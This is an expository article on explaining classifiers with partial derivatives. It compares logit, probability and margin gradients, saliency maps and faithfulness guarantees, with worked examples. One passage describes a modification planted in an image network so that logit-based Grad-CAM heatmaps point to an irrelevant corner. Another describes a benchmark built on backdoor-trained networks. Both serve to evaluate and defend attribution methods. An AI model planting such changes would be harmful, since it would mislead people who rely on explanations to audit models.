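# Explaining classifiers with partial derivatives at a sample: methods, guarantees and limits

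## Classifiers, decision regions and derivatives

A classifier is a function that takes a description of an object and returns a class, such as spam or not spam, or one of a thousand kinds of object in a photograph. Many classifiers, especially neural networks, are right most of the time, but their output includes no reason for the class. Sensitivity-based explanation is one of the older and less computationally demanding ways to supply something like a reason. A user picks one input, computes how fast the classifier's output changes as each part of that input changes, and uses these rates as scores for the parts. The rates are partial derivatives, which a computer can calculate quickly for most neural networks. It is harder to establish what they reveal about the decision, because they describe the classifier at one point, whereas a decision holds over a whole region of inputs.

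### From features to a label

The input to a classifier is a list of numbers, x = (x1, …, xd). Each number is a feature, such as a blood pressure, the count of a word in an email or the brightness of a pixel. From the features the classifier computes a raw score for every class, the logit, which can be any real number. Most neural networks then turn the logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities with the softmax function:

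p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "fox" and "dog" into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest probability, here "cat". Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so this is also the class with the highest logit. With two classes, a single logit z is enough. The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), converts z into the probability of the positive class, and the label is positive exactly when z is above 0.

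A classifier gives every input one label, which partitions the input space into at most as many parts as there are classes (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*). The set of inputs that share a label is a decision region, and the surface between two regions, where the two classes score equally, is a decision boundary. A region can consist of separate pieces. Baehrens and colleagues draw a case with three clusters in a row, the middle one from one class and the outer two from the other, so the outer class's region lies on both sides of the middle class's region.

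Differentiating the label is not useful. The label is constant inside each region, so its derivative there is zero, and it has no derivative at the boundary because it jumps. Sensitivity methods therefore differentiate one of the smooth quantities used to determine the label (a logit, a probability or a difference of two logits), and the choice affects the scores.

### Derivatives of a small classifier

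Take a classifier with two features and the logit

z(x1, x2) = x1² + x2 − 4

which returns the positive label where z is above 0. Its decision boundary is the curve x2 = 4 − x1², a parabola that opens downwards from its top at (0, 4). The negative region lies under the curve and the positive region above it.

The partial derivative of z with respect to x1, written ∂z/∂x1, is the rate at which z changes when x1 moves and x2 stays put. Formally it is the limit of [z(x1 + h, x2) − z(x1, x2)] / h as h shrinks to 0. For this classifier ∂z/∂x1 = 2·x1 and ∂z/∂x2 = 1. The gradient, ∇z, collects the partial derivatives into one list, here (2·x1, 1), and a gradient score is one entry of that list at the input that the user wants to explain. Three points will serve as test cases:

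| Point | (x1, x2) | z | Probability of the positive class | Label | Gradient of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | −4 | 0.02 | negative | (0, 1) |
| B | (1, 0) | −3 | 0.05 | negative | (2, 1) |
| C | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | positive | (4, 1) |

At B a small increase in x1 raises z twice as fast as the same increase in x2, and at C four times as fast. At A the score of x1 is 0, which is the correct rate of change there but is easily misread as meaning that x1 is irrelevant. If x1 moves from 0 to 3 while x2 stays at 0, z rises to 5, well inside the positive region.

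Features seldom change one at a time. The directional derivative is the rate at which z changes when the input moves along any direction u of length 1. Multiplying the gradient and u entry by entry and adding the products gives this rate: ∇z · u = (∂z/∂x1)·u1 + (∂z/∂x2)·u2. A move from C along (0.6, 0.8) raises z at a rate of 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.2. z rises fastest in the direction of the gradient, where the rate equals the gradient's length (√17 at C, or about 4.12). The rate is 0 at right angles to the gradient.

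The first-order Taylor expansion puts the same information to use as a prediction. It replaces the function near x with a linear one:

z(x + d) ≈ z(x) + ∇z(x) · d

If x1 increases by 0.1 from C, the expansion gives 1.4, and the true value is 1.41. If x1 decreases by 1 from C, the expansion gives −3, and the true value is −2.

Gradient scores also depend on units. If x1 is a length in metres, its score at C is 4 per metre. In centimetres, the score is 0.04 per centimetre, which is lower than the score of x2, though the classifier is the same. Pizarroso Gonzalo (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques Based on Partial Derivatives*, therefore advises users to normalise the inputs (put them on a common scale) before comparing derivatives.

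A neural network is a much longer formula, but the same calculus applies. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. By the chain rule, the derivative of an output with respect to an input is a sum over all the paths that connect the two, and each path adds the product of the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*). Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, computes this sum for all features in one backward pass.

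A ReLU network uses the nonlinear function max(0, s), which has slope 1 where s is positive and slope 0 where s is negative. If a change in the input switches no unit on or off, these slopes stay the same, and so does the gradient. A linear piece is a part of input space where the gradient is constant in this way. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) build a tiny ReLU network that returns the larger of two positive features, max(x1, x2). Its gradient is (1, 0) where x1 is larger and (0, 1) where x2 is larger, and it changes abruptly on the line where they are equal. The classifier z has no linear pieces, because its gradient changes whenever x1 changes.

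The gradient depends on training as well as architecture. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify inputs correctly after small worst-case changes. The result is called a robust model, to distinguish it from the standard model that ordinary training produces.

### Sensitivity and attribution

Gradient scores measure sensitivity, which is how the output would change if the input moved. People who ask for an explanation often want attribution instead, which is how much each feature contributed to the current output. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis shows what would make the image more or less of a car, but not what makes it a car in the first place.

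*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a heatmap of gradient scores as marking the pixels to change to make an image look more or less like the predicted class. These can be very different from the pixels that led to the prediction. Suppose a twig hides part of a rooster. Repainting the twig might raise the "rooster" score a good deal, so its pixels can get high gradient scores, but nobody would claim that the twig made the network answer "rooster".

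Montavon and colleagues also make the point arithmetically. They use the squared partial derivatives as scores, which add up to the squared length of the gradient, so the scores divide up the function's steepness at a point and don't measure its value there. At C the scores sum to 16 + 1 = 17, while the logit is 1; at B they sum to 4 + 1 = 5, while the logit is −3.

Even in a linear model, how sensitive the output is to an input differs from how much that input contributes to the output. Ancona and colleagues give the example of forecasting total capital in ten years from two investments as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. Because the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, the derivatives are 1.05 and 10 whatever the sums invested. If someone puts 10,000 euros into the first investment and 100 into the second, the first contributes 10,500 to the final capital and the second 1,000. The derivatives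 are useful for deciding where to invest one more euro, while multiplying each derivative by the sum invested shows where the final capital came from.

Those products implicitly assume that the alternative to investing is to invest nothing. Attribution always needs such a reference input, or baseline. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) partly reveals it by framing the question as what brought the function to its value rather than to zero. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the usual target explicitly as f(x) − f(x'), the output at the input x minus the output at the baseline x'. Scores that add up to this difference satisfy completeness.

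The classifier z is a sum of a term in x1 and a term in x2, so each feature's contribution to a change in the logit is the change in its own term. With A as the baseline, the logit at B has risen by 1. All of that rise comes from x1, since x2 has not changed, yet the gradient at B gives x2 a score of 1. At C the logit has risen by 5, of which x1 contributes 4 and x2 contributes 1. These contributions match the gradient at C, (4, 1), only because x1² happens to equal 2·x1 when x1 is 2. With B as the baseline, the contributions at C are 3 and 1, but the gradient is still (4, 1).

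Attribution gets harder when features are multiplied together. Sarpong and Commey take f = x1·x2 at the point (1, 1). Measured from the baseline (0, 0), the output has risen by 1, but changing either feature alone would have left it at 0, and two standard methods credit each feature with one half. From the baseline (1, 0), x2 gets all the credit. Sarpong and Commey regard both answers as valid, each relative to its own baseline. The gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 1) and requires no baseline. Sensitivity has this advantage because it measures how the output responds to small changes in each feature, rather than how much each feature contributed to a change from a baseline.

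Papers use "attribution" and "local" in different ways. Ancona and colleagues apply "attribution" to both kinds of score, calling them "local" when they describe infinitesimal changes around the input and "global" when they describe effects relative to a baseline. Sarpong and Commey call any explanation of a single prediction "local", and they count raw gradients among the attribution methods while noting that they lack completeness. Keeping "attribution" for scores meant to divide up an output is less confusing.

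Which question is better depends on what the explanation is for. Baehrens and colleagues were thinking of drug discovery, where chemists start from a promising compound and must decide how to modify it. They need to know how a modification would change the prediction, so sensitivity is the right thing to measure. But if a loan applicant asks why the bank refused her, a list of derivatives could mislead her about the reasons even if every derivative were correct.

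### From whole data sets to single decisions

The idea is about as old as the practical use of neural networks. Pizarroso Gonzalo credits a 1995 paper by Dimopoulos and colleagues with defining a model's sensitivity as the partial derivative of its output with respect to an input. *Determining the Significance of Input Parameters using Sensitivity Analysis* (Engelbrecht, Cloete and Zurada, 1995) examined which inputs matter to a network. A typical aim in that decade was pruning, which made networks smaller by removing inputs that hardly affected the output across the whole dataset. Researchers therefore summarised the derivatives over many samples and had little interest in any single sample.

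Baehrens and colleagues objected that such an "ensemble view" cannot explain a single decision, and that decision trees were the only common classifiers that offered such explanations. They proposed taking the gradient of the class probability at the individual input. A toy data set shows how a feature's importance over the whole data set can differ from its importance at one input. One class fills a triangle in a plane with two features, and a feature-selection method correctly concludes that both features are equally important. Both matter along the hypotenuse and at the corners, but along each of the other two edges the classification depends almost entirely on one of them.

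Baehrens and colleagues' second example uses the Iris data, which has four measurements on each of 150 flowers, and a classifier that separates the species *Iris versicolor* from two others. Petal size is the main feature distinguishing both of the other species from *versicolor*, but in opposite directions, since *Iris setosa* has smaller petals and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. A single importance figure for petal size would be high and would hide the difference in direction. The example is small, and the gradients had to be estimated from a smooth approximation of the classifier, but neither fact affects the point about averages.

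*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) extended derivative-based explanations to image networks. In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, so the paper approximates it near the given image with a first-order Taylor expansion and uses the derivatives as the weights. The result is a saliency map, in which each pixel's brightness is the absolute value of its derivative or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value among its colour channels. One backward pass is enough to compute the map.

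Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels in a saliency map to fall on the object, and a public localisation contest gave them some evidence. They used saliency maps from a network trained on 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 classes to draw boxes around objects. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike their network, was trained for localisation. The maps evidently carry information about where an object is. But the error rate does not measure the maps alone, because a colour-segmentation step first filled in parts of the object that the maps had missed.

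Saliency maps are still standard teaching material. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) defines them as Simonyan and colleagues did, by the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to every pixel, and warns that the raw maps tend to be noisy. It also describes a pixel with a large gradient as one that the network is "looking at", which can lead readers to mistake sensitivity for attribution. A large derivative means that the score would change quickly if the pixel changed slightly, not necessarily that the pixel contributed much to the present score, as the example of the twig in front of the rooster would show.

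## Which output is differentiated: probability, logit or margin

The phrase "the gradient of the classifier" is ambiguous. At the same input, the gradients of a logit, a probability and a difference of two logits can differ in length, in sign and in which feature gets the highest score.

Baehrens and colleagues differentiate a probability. Their Definition 1 is for the Bayes classifier, an ideal classifier that knows the true distribution of the data and picks the most probable class. If g*(x0) is the class it picks at the input x0, the explanation is

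ζ(x0) = ∂/∂x P(Y ≠ g*(x0) | X = x) at x = x0

This is the gradient of the probability that the class is not the predicted one, so a positive entry means that increasing the feature makes the predicted class less likely. Definition 2 is for a trained classifier with two classes and uses the gradient of the positive-class probability, η(x0) = ∇p(x0), whichever label x0 has.

When applied to the same probabilities, the two definitions give the same scores at inputs with a negative label and scores with opposite signs at inputs with a positive label. At point C of the small classifier, Definition 2 gives x1 a score of 0.79 and Definition 1 gives it −0.79. Readers who don't know which definition a chart uses may get every sign backwards.

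### Probability gradients shrink at confident points

With two classes, differentiating the logistic function with respect to z gives exp(−z)/(1 + exp(−z))², which equals p(1 − p), and the chain rule then gives

∇p = p(1 − p)∇z

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature, so at any single input the gradients of p and z point in the same direction and rank the features identically. The factor varies between inputs, from 0.25 on the decision boundary towards 0 as p approaches 0 or 1.

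| Point | z | p | Gradient of z | Gradient of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0) | −4 | 0.018 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.018) |
| (0, −4) | −8 | 0.0003 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.0003) |
| C (2, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | (4, 1) | (0.79, 0.20) |
| (3, 1) | 6 | 0.998 | (6, 1) | (0.015, 0.002) |

The logit score of x2 is the same at A and at (0, −4), but its probability score is about 53 times higher at A. The two scores can also rank points in opposite orders. From C to (3, 1), the logit score of x1 rises from 4 to 6 while its probability score falls from 0.79 to 0.015.

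Both sets of scores are correct. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so one more unit of x2 multiplies the odds of the positive class by the same factor (about 2.7) at A and at (0, −4). That unit adds about 0.03 to the probability at A and 0.0006 at (0, −4). Comparing derivatives of the probability across samples can mislead, because a small value can mean either that the feature has little influence on the logit or only that the predicted probability is already close to 0 or 1. Dividing the derivative by p(1 − p) separates the two cases. Averaging probability gradients over many samples has the same weakness, since samples near the decision boundary contribute most of the average.

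### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the choice of output affects the direction of the gradient as well as its length. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the slopes of the softmax function: the derivative of p_c is p_c(1 − p_c) with respect to its own logit and −p_c·p_k with respect to the logit of another class k. Applying the chain rule and regrouping the terms gives

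∇p_c = p_c · Σ p_k (∇z_c − ∇z_k), summed over all classes k other than c

If c is the predicted class, each bracket is the gradient of a margin, which is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of a rival class. The probability gradient is therefore a weighted sum of margin gradients, with the most weight on the most probable rival classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same formula for the heatmaps of Grad-CAM, a method that applies gradients to a network's internal feature maps.

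Suppose that, for the earlier image with probabilities of 0.67 for "cat", 0.24 for "fox" and 0.09 for "dog", pointed ears raise the three logits at rates of 3, 3 and 0, and a short muzzle changes them at rates of 2, −1 and 0. The ears matter more for the cat logit (3 against 2), but the muzzle matters more for the cat probability (0.61 against 0.18), because pointed ears raise the fox logit as much as the cat logit. For the margin between cat and fox, the scores are 0 for the ears and 3 for the muzzle, while for the margin between cat and dog they are 3 and 2. The derivative of a margin shows which features favour one class over another, so the user has to name the other class.

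Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated experiments that Wang and Wang had published in 2022. Using nine networks trained on ImageNet, they changed every pixel by at most 0.003 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the direction given by the sign of its score. Changes based on the logit gradient raised the logit. Changes based on the margin over the strongest rival, or on a weighted contrast with all rivals that is proportional to the probability gradient, raised the probability and the accuracy. Following the gradient of a quantity should raise that quantity, so the outcome is, as Eriksson and colleagues write, very much expected. The experiment confirms that the choice of output matters in real networks, but it can't establish that one output gives the better explanation.

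Their second experiment used a network that recognises 200 species of bird, and images whose second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They kept the regions that Grad-CAM scored as favouring this runner-up and blurred the rest. On average, this raised the runner-up's share of the two leading species' combined probability from 0.29 to 0.46 when the scores came from the logit, and to 0.76 when they came from the probability. The contrast between classes evidently helps to find what separates two similar birds. When one species dominated, the regions that favoured it were about equally effective with either output.

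### Adding the same function to every logit

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, which has an awkward consequence for logit gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider a second classifier that adds one function of the input, g(x), to every logit of the first. Its probability for class c is

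exp(z_c + g) / Σ exp(z_k + g) = exp(g)·exp(z_c) / (exp(g)·Σ exp(z_k)) = p_c

The factor exp(g) cancels, so the two classifiers give every input the same probabilities and the same label. But the gradient of each logit is now ∇z_c + ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function.

The two-feature classifier can be written with two logits, z for the positive class and 0 for the negative class, because softmax then gives exp(z)/(exp(z) + 1), the same p as before. Adding g = 5·x1 to both logits changes the gradient of the positive logit at A from (0, 1) to (5, 1). The score of x1 rises from 0 to five times the score of x2, although every prediction stays the same. With g = −z, the positive logit is 0 at every input, and so are all of its gradient scores.

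Differences between logits avoid this problem because g cancels in the subtraction. In the example with g = 5·x1, the negative logit has a gradient of (5, 0) at A, but the positive logit minus the negative one still has a gradient of (0, 1). (The predicted class at A is negative, so its margin is the negative logit minus the positive one, which has a gradient of (0, −1) with or without g.) Since z_c − z_k = log(p_c/p_k), the probabilities determine every margin but no individual logit. The margin also avoids the factor p(1 − p) that shrinks probability gradients, and it is zero on the boundary, which makes it useful for estimating distances to it.

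Lerma and Lucas suggest the logarithm of the probability as another output to differentiate. Its gradient is ∇p_c/p_c, which doesn't change when the same quantity is added to every logit. Dividing by p_c keeps the gradient from shrinking when p_c is close to 0, but not when it is close to 1, as it often is for the predicted class, which is usually the one that needs explaining. In their preliminary tests, heatmaps from log-probabilities seldom differed noticeably from those from probabilities.

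Two classifiers with approximately equal outputs can have very different gradients, even of their probabilities and margins. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a tiny, rapid ripple in a function can have a very large slope. Adding 0.01·sin(1000·x1) to z alone changes z by at most 0.01, but it changes the score of x1 at A from 0 to 10. They also note that the gradient of the training loss, which is minus the log-probability of the correct class, is close to zero for confidently classified samples, so noise left over from training can easily dominate it.

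Adding the same term to every logit can also change logit-based explanations of full-sized networks. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), Lerma and Lucas modify VGG19, a standard image network trained on ImageNet. They sum the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiply the sum by 10 and add the result to every logit. Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the logits then highlight the top left corner, whether the class is a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities do not change. Further training would not undo the modification, because the added term has no effect on the loss.

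Lerma and Lucas worry that somebody could plant such a change in a public model, and they think a similar shift could conceivably arise by accident. Their examples prove that such a change can be planted, but they are not evidence that ordinary training produces shifts large enough to spoil a saliency map.

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses networks trained to return a chosen class whenever an image contains a certain trigger pattern, so the experimenters know which pixels are responsible. On three image datasets, gradient methods located the trigger better when applied to logits than to probabilities. Yang and colleagues also replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the corresponding pixels of the clean image and counted how often the trigger still worked. On that measure, neither output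 was consistently better, and the difference between them narrowed as the number of classes grew. The benchmark favours logits, however, because its trigger is tied to one class, whereas a feature such as pointed ears is shared by cats and foxes.

### Logit gradients as a model of the data

If logit gradients can be almost anything, it is puzzling that they are informative in ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier contains an implicit model of how the data are distributed. Define a joint density of inputs and classes by

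p(x, c) = exp(z_c(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Applying Bayes' rule to this density to find the probability of class c given x returns the softmax formula, so the definition is consistent with the classifier's own predictions. If the classes are equally common, it follows that

∇ log p(x | c) = ∇z_c(x)

On this reading, the gradient of the "cat" logit points toward inputs that are more typical of cats under the implicit model. Adding g to every logit changes how likely each input is under that model, but not the class probabilities given the input. The density exists only if exp(z_c) has a finite integral over the input space. This holds for images with bounded pixel values and continuous logits, but fails for the two-feature classifier on the whole plane, where exp(x1² + x2 − 4) grows without limit.

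Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that logit gradients look meaningful to the extent that this implicit density resembles the true one. To test this, they varied the quality of the implicit density using score matching, which fits a density through its derivatives alone. Score matching minimises the sum of the log-density's second derivatives plus half the squared length of its gradient, averaged over the training data, which encourages the density to peak at real images. They added an approximation of this quantity to the usual training loss of an 18-layer network (a ResNet-18) on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For comparison, they trained one network with a penalty meant to worsen the density ("anti-score-matching") and another with a penalty on the length of the gradient.

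The densities were checked by starting from random inputs and following the logit gradient uphill to generate images for each class. A separately trained classifier then labelled the images, and its labels were compared with the intended classes.

| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
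| Gradient-length penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Srinivas and Fleuret tested the gradients by setting the pixels with the smallest gradient scores to the image's mean value and measuring the remaining accuracy. If the scores are good, these pixels should matter little. Accuracy fell least with score matching and the gradient-length penalty, and most with anti-score-matching. Because the first two networks might tolerate damaged images better, they also used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to delete from the ordinary network's inputs. Gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks still did better than the ordinary network's own. The same pattern appeared on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10.

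These results fit the hypothesis but don't isolate the density as the cause. Score matching includes a penalty on the length of the gradient, and that penalty alone produced the most recognisable images in the main comparison, so smoother logits might account for much of the improvement. The accuracy lost to score matching also varies with the penalty strength. In a search over penalty strengths, one setting reached 75.37% accuracy with 85.64% of generated images recognised. But the recognition rate varied irregularly from one setting to the next, so it is hard to see a simple link between the strength of score matching and the quality of the density.

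In the second deletion test, another network's gradients were better at finding the pixels that an ordinary network can do without, probably because of what they capture about photographs in general. Srinivas and Fleuret draw a similar conclusion and advise practitioners to avoid explanations based on logit gradients where they can.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) tested the density idea more directly in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They took an independent estimate of the gradient of the log-density from a diffusion model (a type of image generator) and compared it with classifiers' gradients, using a measure of visual similarity designed to match human judgement. Similarity rose as they trained networks to be more robust, but beyond an intermediate level of robustness, both similarity and accuracy fell.

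Srinivas and colleagues also revise the hypothesis. They argue that good gradients follow the signal, meaning the part of the data that carries information about the class, rather than the whole distribution. They prove that an ideal classifier's gradient has no component along the uninformative part, such as a background that is independent of the class. This is plausible because a background that is equally likely under every class adds the same term to every class's log-density. That term cancels in the probabilities but may not cancel in a single logit.

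### Classifiers without a usable score

Some classifiers return only a label and no output that can sensibly be differentiated. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, takes a vote among the training examples closest to the input, and the result changes in jumps. A support vector machine (SVM) instead labels the input by the sign of a smooth score, f(x) = Σ α_i k(x_i, x) + b, where the α_i and b are learned numbers and k is often a bell-shaped function centred on the training point x_i.

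Baehrens and colleagues warn that the derivative of such a score can point the wrong way outside the data. Suppose there is one feature, with a positive cluster around 2 and a negative cluster around −2, and the score is

f(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²) − exp(−(x + 2)²)

The label is positive for every x above 0. At x = 3, beyond the positive cluster, f is about 0.37 and its derivative is about −0.74. A user who wants to make the label negative would wrongly conclude from the derivative that x should increase. That would move the input further from the negative cluster, and the label would never change. The score falls because all bumps fade with distance, not because the negative class has become more likely. Fitting a logistic curve to turn f into a probability, a standard remedy for SVMs, would not help, because the derivative of an increasing function of f has the same sign as the derivative of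 f.

Baehrens and colleagues instead differentiate a Parzen-window approximation of the classifier. They label a set of points with the original classifier and place a Gaussian of width σ on each. The estimated probability of a class at x is the total height at x of that class's Gaussians, divided by the total height of all the Gaussians. They choose the σ for which the approximation disagrees with the original classifier on the fewest test points. Definition 3 is then the gradient, at x0, of the estimated probability of any class other than the one the original classifier gave to x0. Using the original classifier's label keeps the gradient's signs consistent with that classifier's decisions.

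The formula for Definition 3 is long, but it simplifies to

ζ̂(x0) = P(1 − P)(m_other − m_same) / σ²

Here P is the estimated probability of the label at x0, and m_same and m_other are the average positions of the points with that label and with other labels, each point weighted by the height of its bump at x0. The explanation therefore points from nearby examples of the current class towards nearby examples of other classes. With the two bumps of the SVM example, one for each class, the estimated probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + exp(−8x)). This rises with x everywhere, so its derivative has the right sign at x = 3, but the factor P(1 − P) makes the derivative tiny there.

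Baehrens and colleagues tried the method on an SVM that distinguishes handwritten twos from eights in 256-pixel images. Their imitation of the SVM disagreed with it on only 2% of the test digits. Changing a two in the direction given by its explanation often added the strokes it needed to become an eight, but some eights never turned into twos.

Close agreement on labels does not guarantee a useful gradient. On a toy problem, the σ that matched the SVM best gave zero vectors deep inside the decision regions, where the labels don't vary. A larger σ gave vectors pointing towards the boundary there too, but a still larger one made some of them point the wrong way. The explanation therefore depends partly on the choice of σ. Because the method uses only labels, it gives identical explanations for any two classifiers that agree on every label, even if their internal scores differ greatly.

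The gradient of a genuine probability can still be misleading far from the data. Gaussian process classifiers, which Baehrens and colleagues use for Definition 2, return probabilities near 0.5 where they have seen no training examples. On the outer edge of a negative region, the positive-class probability therefore rises towards 0.5 as the input moves away from all the data, and the gradient points outwards, away from the positive examples. These gradients were too short to see when Baehrens and colleagues drew the arrows to scale, and became conspicuous only when every arrow had the same length.

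## What a derivative at one point guarantees nearby

A partial derivative is a limit, so it describes a classifier's behaviour only as the change in the input shrinks to zero. Users nearly always have a change of definite size in mind, such as a blood pressure ten points lower. A gradient score's reliability in predicting the effect of that change depends on how far from the input the derivative stays about the same.

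*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) formally defines what it means for an explanation to be faithful to a differentiable classifier with continuous features. Qualitative faithfulness requires the sign of a feature's score to match the direction of the feature's effect, and quantitative faithfulness requires the score's size to match the size of the effect. Gradient scores do well on both requirements near the sample, though the claim that only they do so needs some qualification.

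### Matching the direction of change

Let f be the output that the user has chosen to explain, and let S_i be the score a method gives to feature i at the input x. The scores are locally faithful in the qualitative sense if, whenever S_i is positive, small enough increases of feature i raise f and small enough decreases lower it, and whenever S_i is negative, the opposite holds. How small the changes must be may depend on the input.

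The sign of a nonzero gradient score gives the direction in which f changes when the feature increases slightly. The score is the derivative g = ∂f/∂x_i at x, which is the limit of [f(x_i + h) − f(x_i)] / h as h approaches 0, with the other features held fixed. If g is positive, this quotient is also positive for every nonzero h close enough to 0, so the change in f has the same sign as h. If g is negative, the quotient is negative and the change in f has the opposite sign.

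Global faithfulness is stricter because the sign must hold over the whole domain. Potyka and colleagues show with a one-feature classifier that this can be impossible. Its probability for the positive class is φ(x²), where φ is the logistic function, which gives 0.56 at x = −0.5, 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.73 at x = 1. Increasing x from −0.5 to 0 lowers the probability, but increasing it to 1 raises it, so neither a positive nor a negative score at −0.5 is right for both changes. The gradient at −0.5 is about −0.25, which has the right sign only for the change to 0.

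A feature's gradient score can keep one sign everywhere only if f is monotonic in that feature, meaning that f never falls or never rises as the feature increases. The score then never has the wrong sign, since a function that never falls has no negative derivatives. Logistic regression, which applies φ to a weighted sum of the features, is the standard example. The derivative of its probability is p(1 − p)·w_i, which has the same sign as the weight w_i at every input. In the classifier z = x1² + x2 − 4, the score of x2 is positive everywhere, but the score of x1 changes sign at x1 = 0.

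The local definition puts no condition on a score of zero. A method that gives every feature of every input a score of 0 therefore satisfies it, although its scores contain no information. This matters for Potyka and colleagues' claim that every qualitatively faithful method is qualitatively equivalent to gradient scores. Their Proposition 3 establishes only non-strict inequalities:

- if S_i > 0, then ∂f/∂x_i ≥ 0
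- if S_i < 0, then ∂f/∂x_i ≤ 0

If a feature's positive score is faithful, small increases of the feature raise f, so the quotient [f(x_i + h) − f(x_i)] / h is positive for small positive h. The derivative is the limit of this quotient as h approaches 0, so it can't be negative, but it can be zero. For example, the probability given by the classifier φ(x³) rises with x everywhere, so a score of 1 at x = 0 is faithful, but the derivative there is 0.

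A faithful score still never has the opposite sign to a non-zero derivative. A stronger definition can rule out the all-zero method by also requiring a non-zero score wherever small changes in a feature move f consistently in one direction. Every faithful method then agrees in sign with the gradient wherever the derivative is not zero. But the gradient itself fails this definition at x = 0 in the φ(x³) example, where a method that returned 1 would pass.

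Signs also don't determine how the features rank. At C, where the gradient of z is (4, 1), the scores (0.001, 1000) are as faithful in the qualitative sense as the gradient itself, even though they reverse the ranking.

### Matching the size of change

Quantitative faithfulness treats the scores as the slopes of a linear approximation. For a small change d in the input, the output should change by about S · d:

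f(x + d) = f(x) + S · d + r(d)

Here r(d) is the error. If the error must shrink faster than the length of d, so that r(d)/|d| goes to 0, the equation is the definition of the derivative and the only possible S is the gradient. With any other scores, the error shrinks only in proportion to the length of d. Potyka and colleagues therefore conclude that a method whose scores are proportional to changes in the output is either equivalent to gradient scoring or uses a worse approximation of the classifier.

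The approximation is inferior only near the input, as a rival set of scores at C shows. Suppose that a method returns (5, 1) instead of the gradient (4, 1), and that only x1 changes:

| Increase in x1 from C | True change in z | Gradient (4, 1) | Rival (5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The gradient gives the better estimate for increases below 0.5, and the two are equally far off at 0.5. The rival estimate is exact at 1 because 5 is the average slope of z between x1 = 2 and x1 = 3. A user interested in that one change would do better to evaluate the classifier at both points than to differentiate it.

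There is also an exception close to the input, which Proposition 5 of the paper overlooks. The two sets of scores differ by (1, 0). Changing x2 alone is a step at right angles to this difference, so both sets give the same estimate and neither approximation is better. Near the input, the gradient is more accurate than a different set of scores in every direction except those in which their estimates coincide.

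### How small is small enough

The definitions promise that some range exists in which the sign is right, without giving its length. A bound on the second derivative supplies one. Suppose that feature i has the score g at x, and that the second derivative of f along that feature is at most M in size throughout the range of interest. Taylor's theorem then gives

f(x_i + h) − f(x_i) = g·h + r, where |r| ≤ M·h²/2

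The linear term determines the direction as long as it is larger than the error, that is, as long as |g|·|h| > M·h²/2. Dividing by |h| and rearranging gives

|h| < 2|g|/M

The sign of g is guaranteed to be right for changes smaller than this validity radius. In the classifier z, the second derivative along x1 is 2 everywhere and the score at B is 2, so the radius is 2·2/2 = 2. This radius is exact for decreases, because lowering x1 from 1 by less than 2 lowers z, lowering it by exactly 2 returns z to −3, and lowering it further raises z above −3. For increases, the radius is smaller than necessary, since raising x1 from B always raises z. The radius at C is 4. For x2, the second derivative is 0, so the sign holds at any distance.

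Estimating the size of the change accurately requires a shorter step. The error, as a fraction of the estimated change, is at most M|h|/(2|g|). At B, steps of up to 0.2 keep the error within 10%. An increase of 0.2, for example, raises z by 0.44, compared with an estimate of 0.4 from the gradient.

The gradient does not determine M. A second classifier with the logit z − 100(x1 − 1)² has the same logit and gradient at B as z. But increasing x1 by h changes this logit by 2h − 99h², so the positive score of x1 matches the sign of the change only for increases below about 0.02. Identical gradient scores can therefore have validity radii that differ by a factor of 99.

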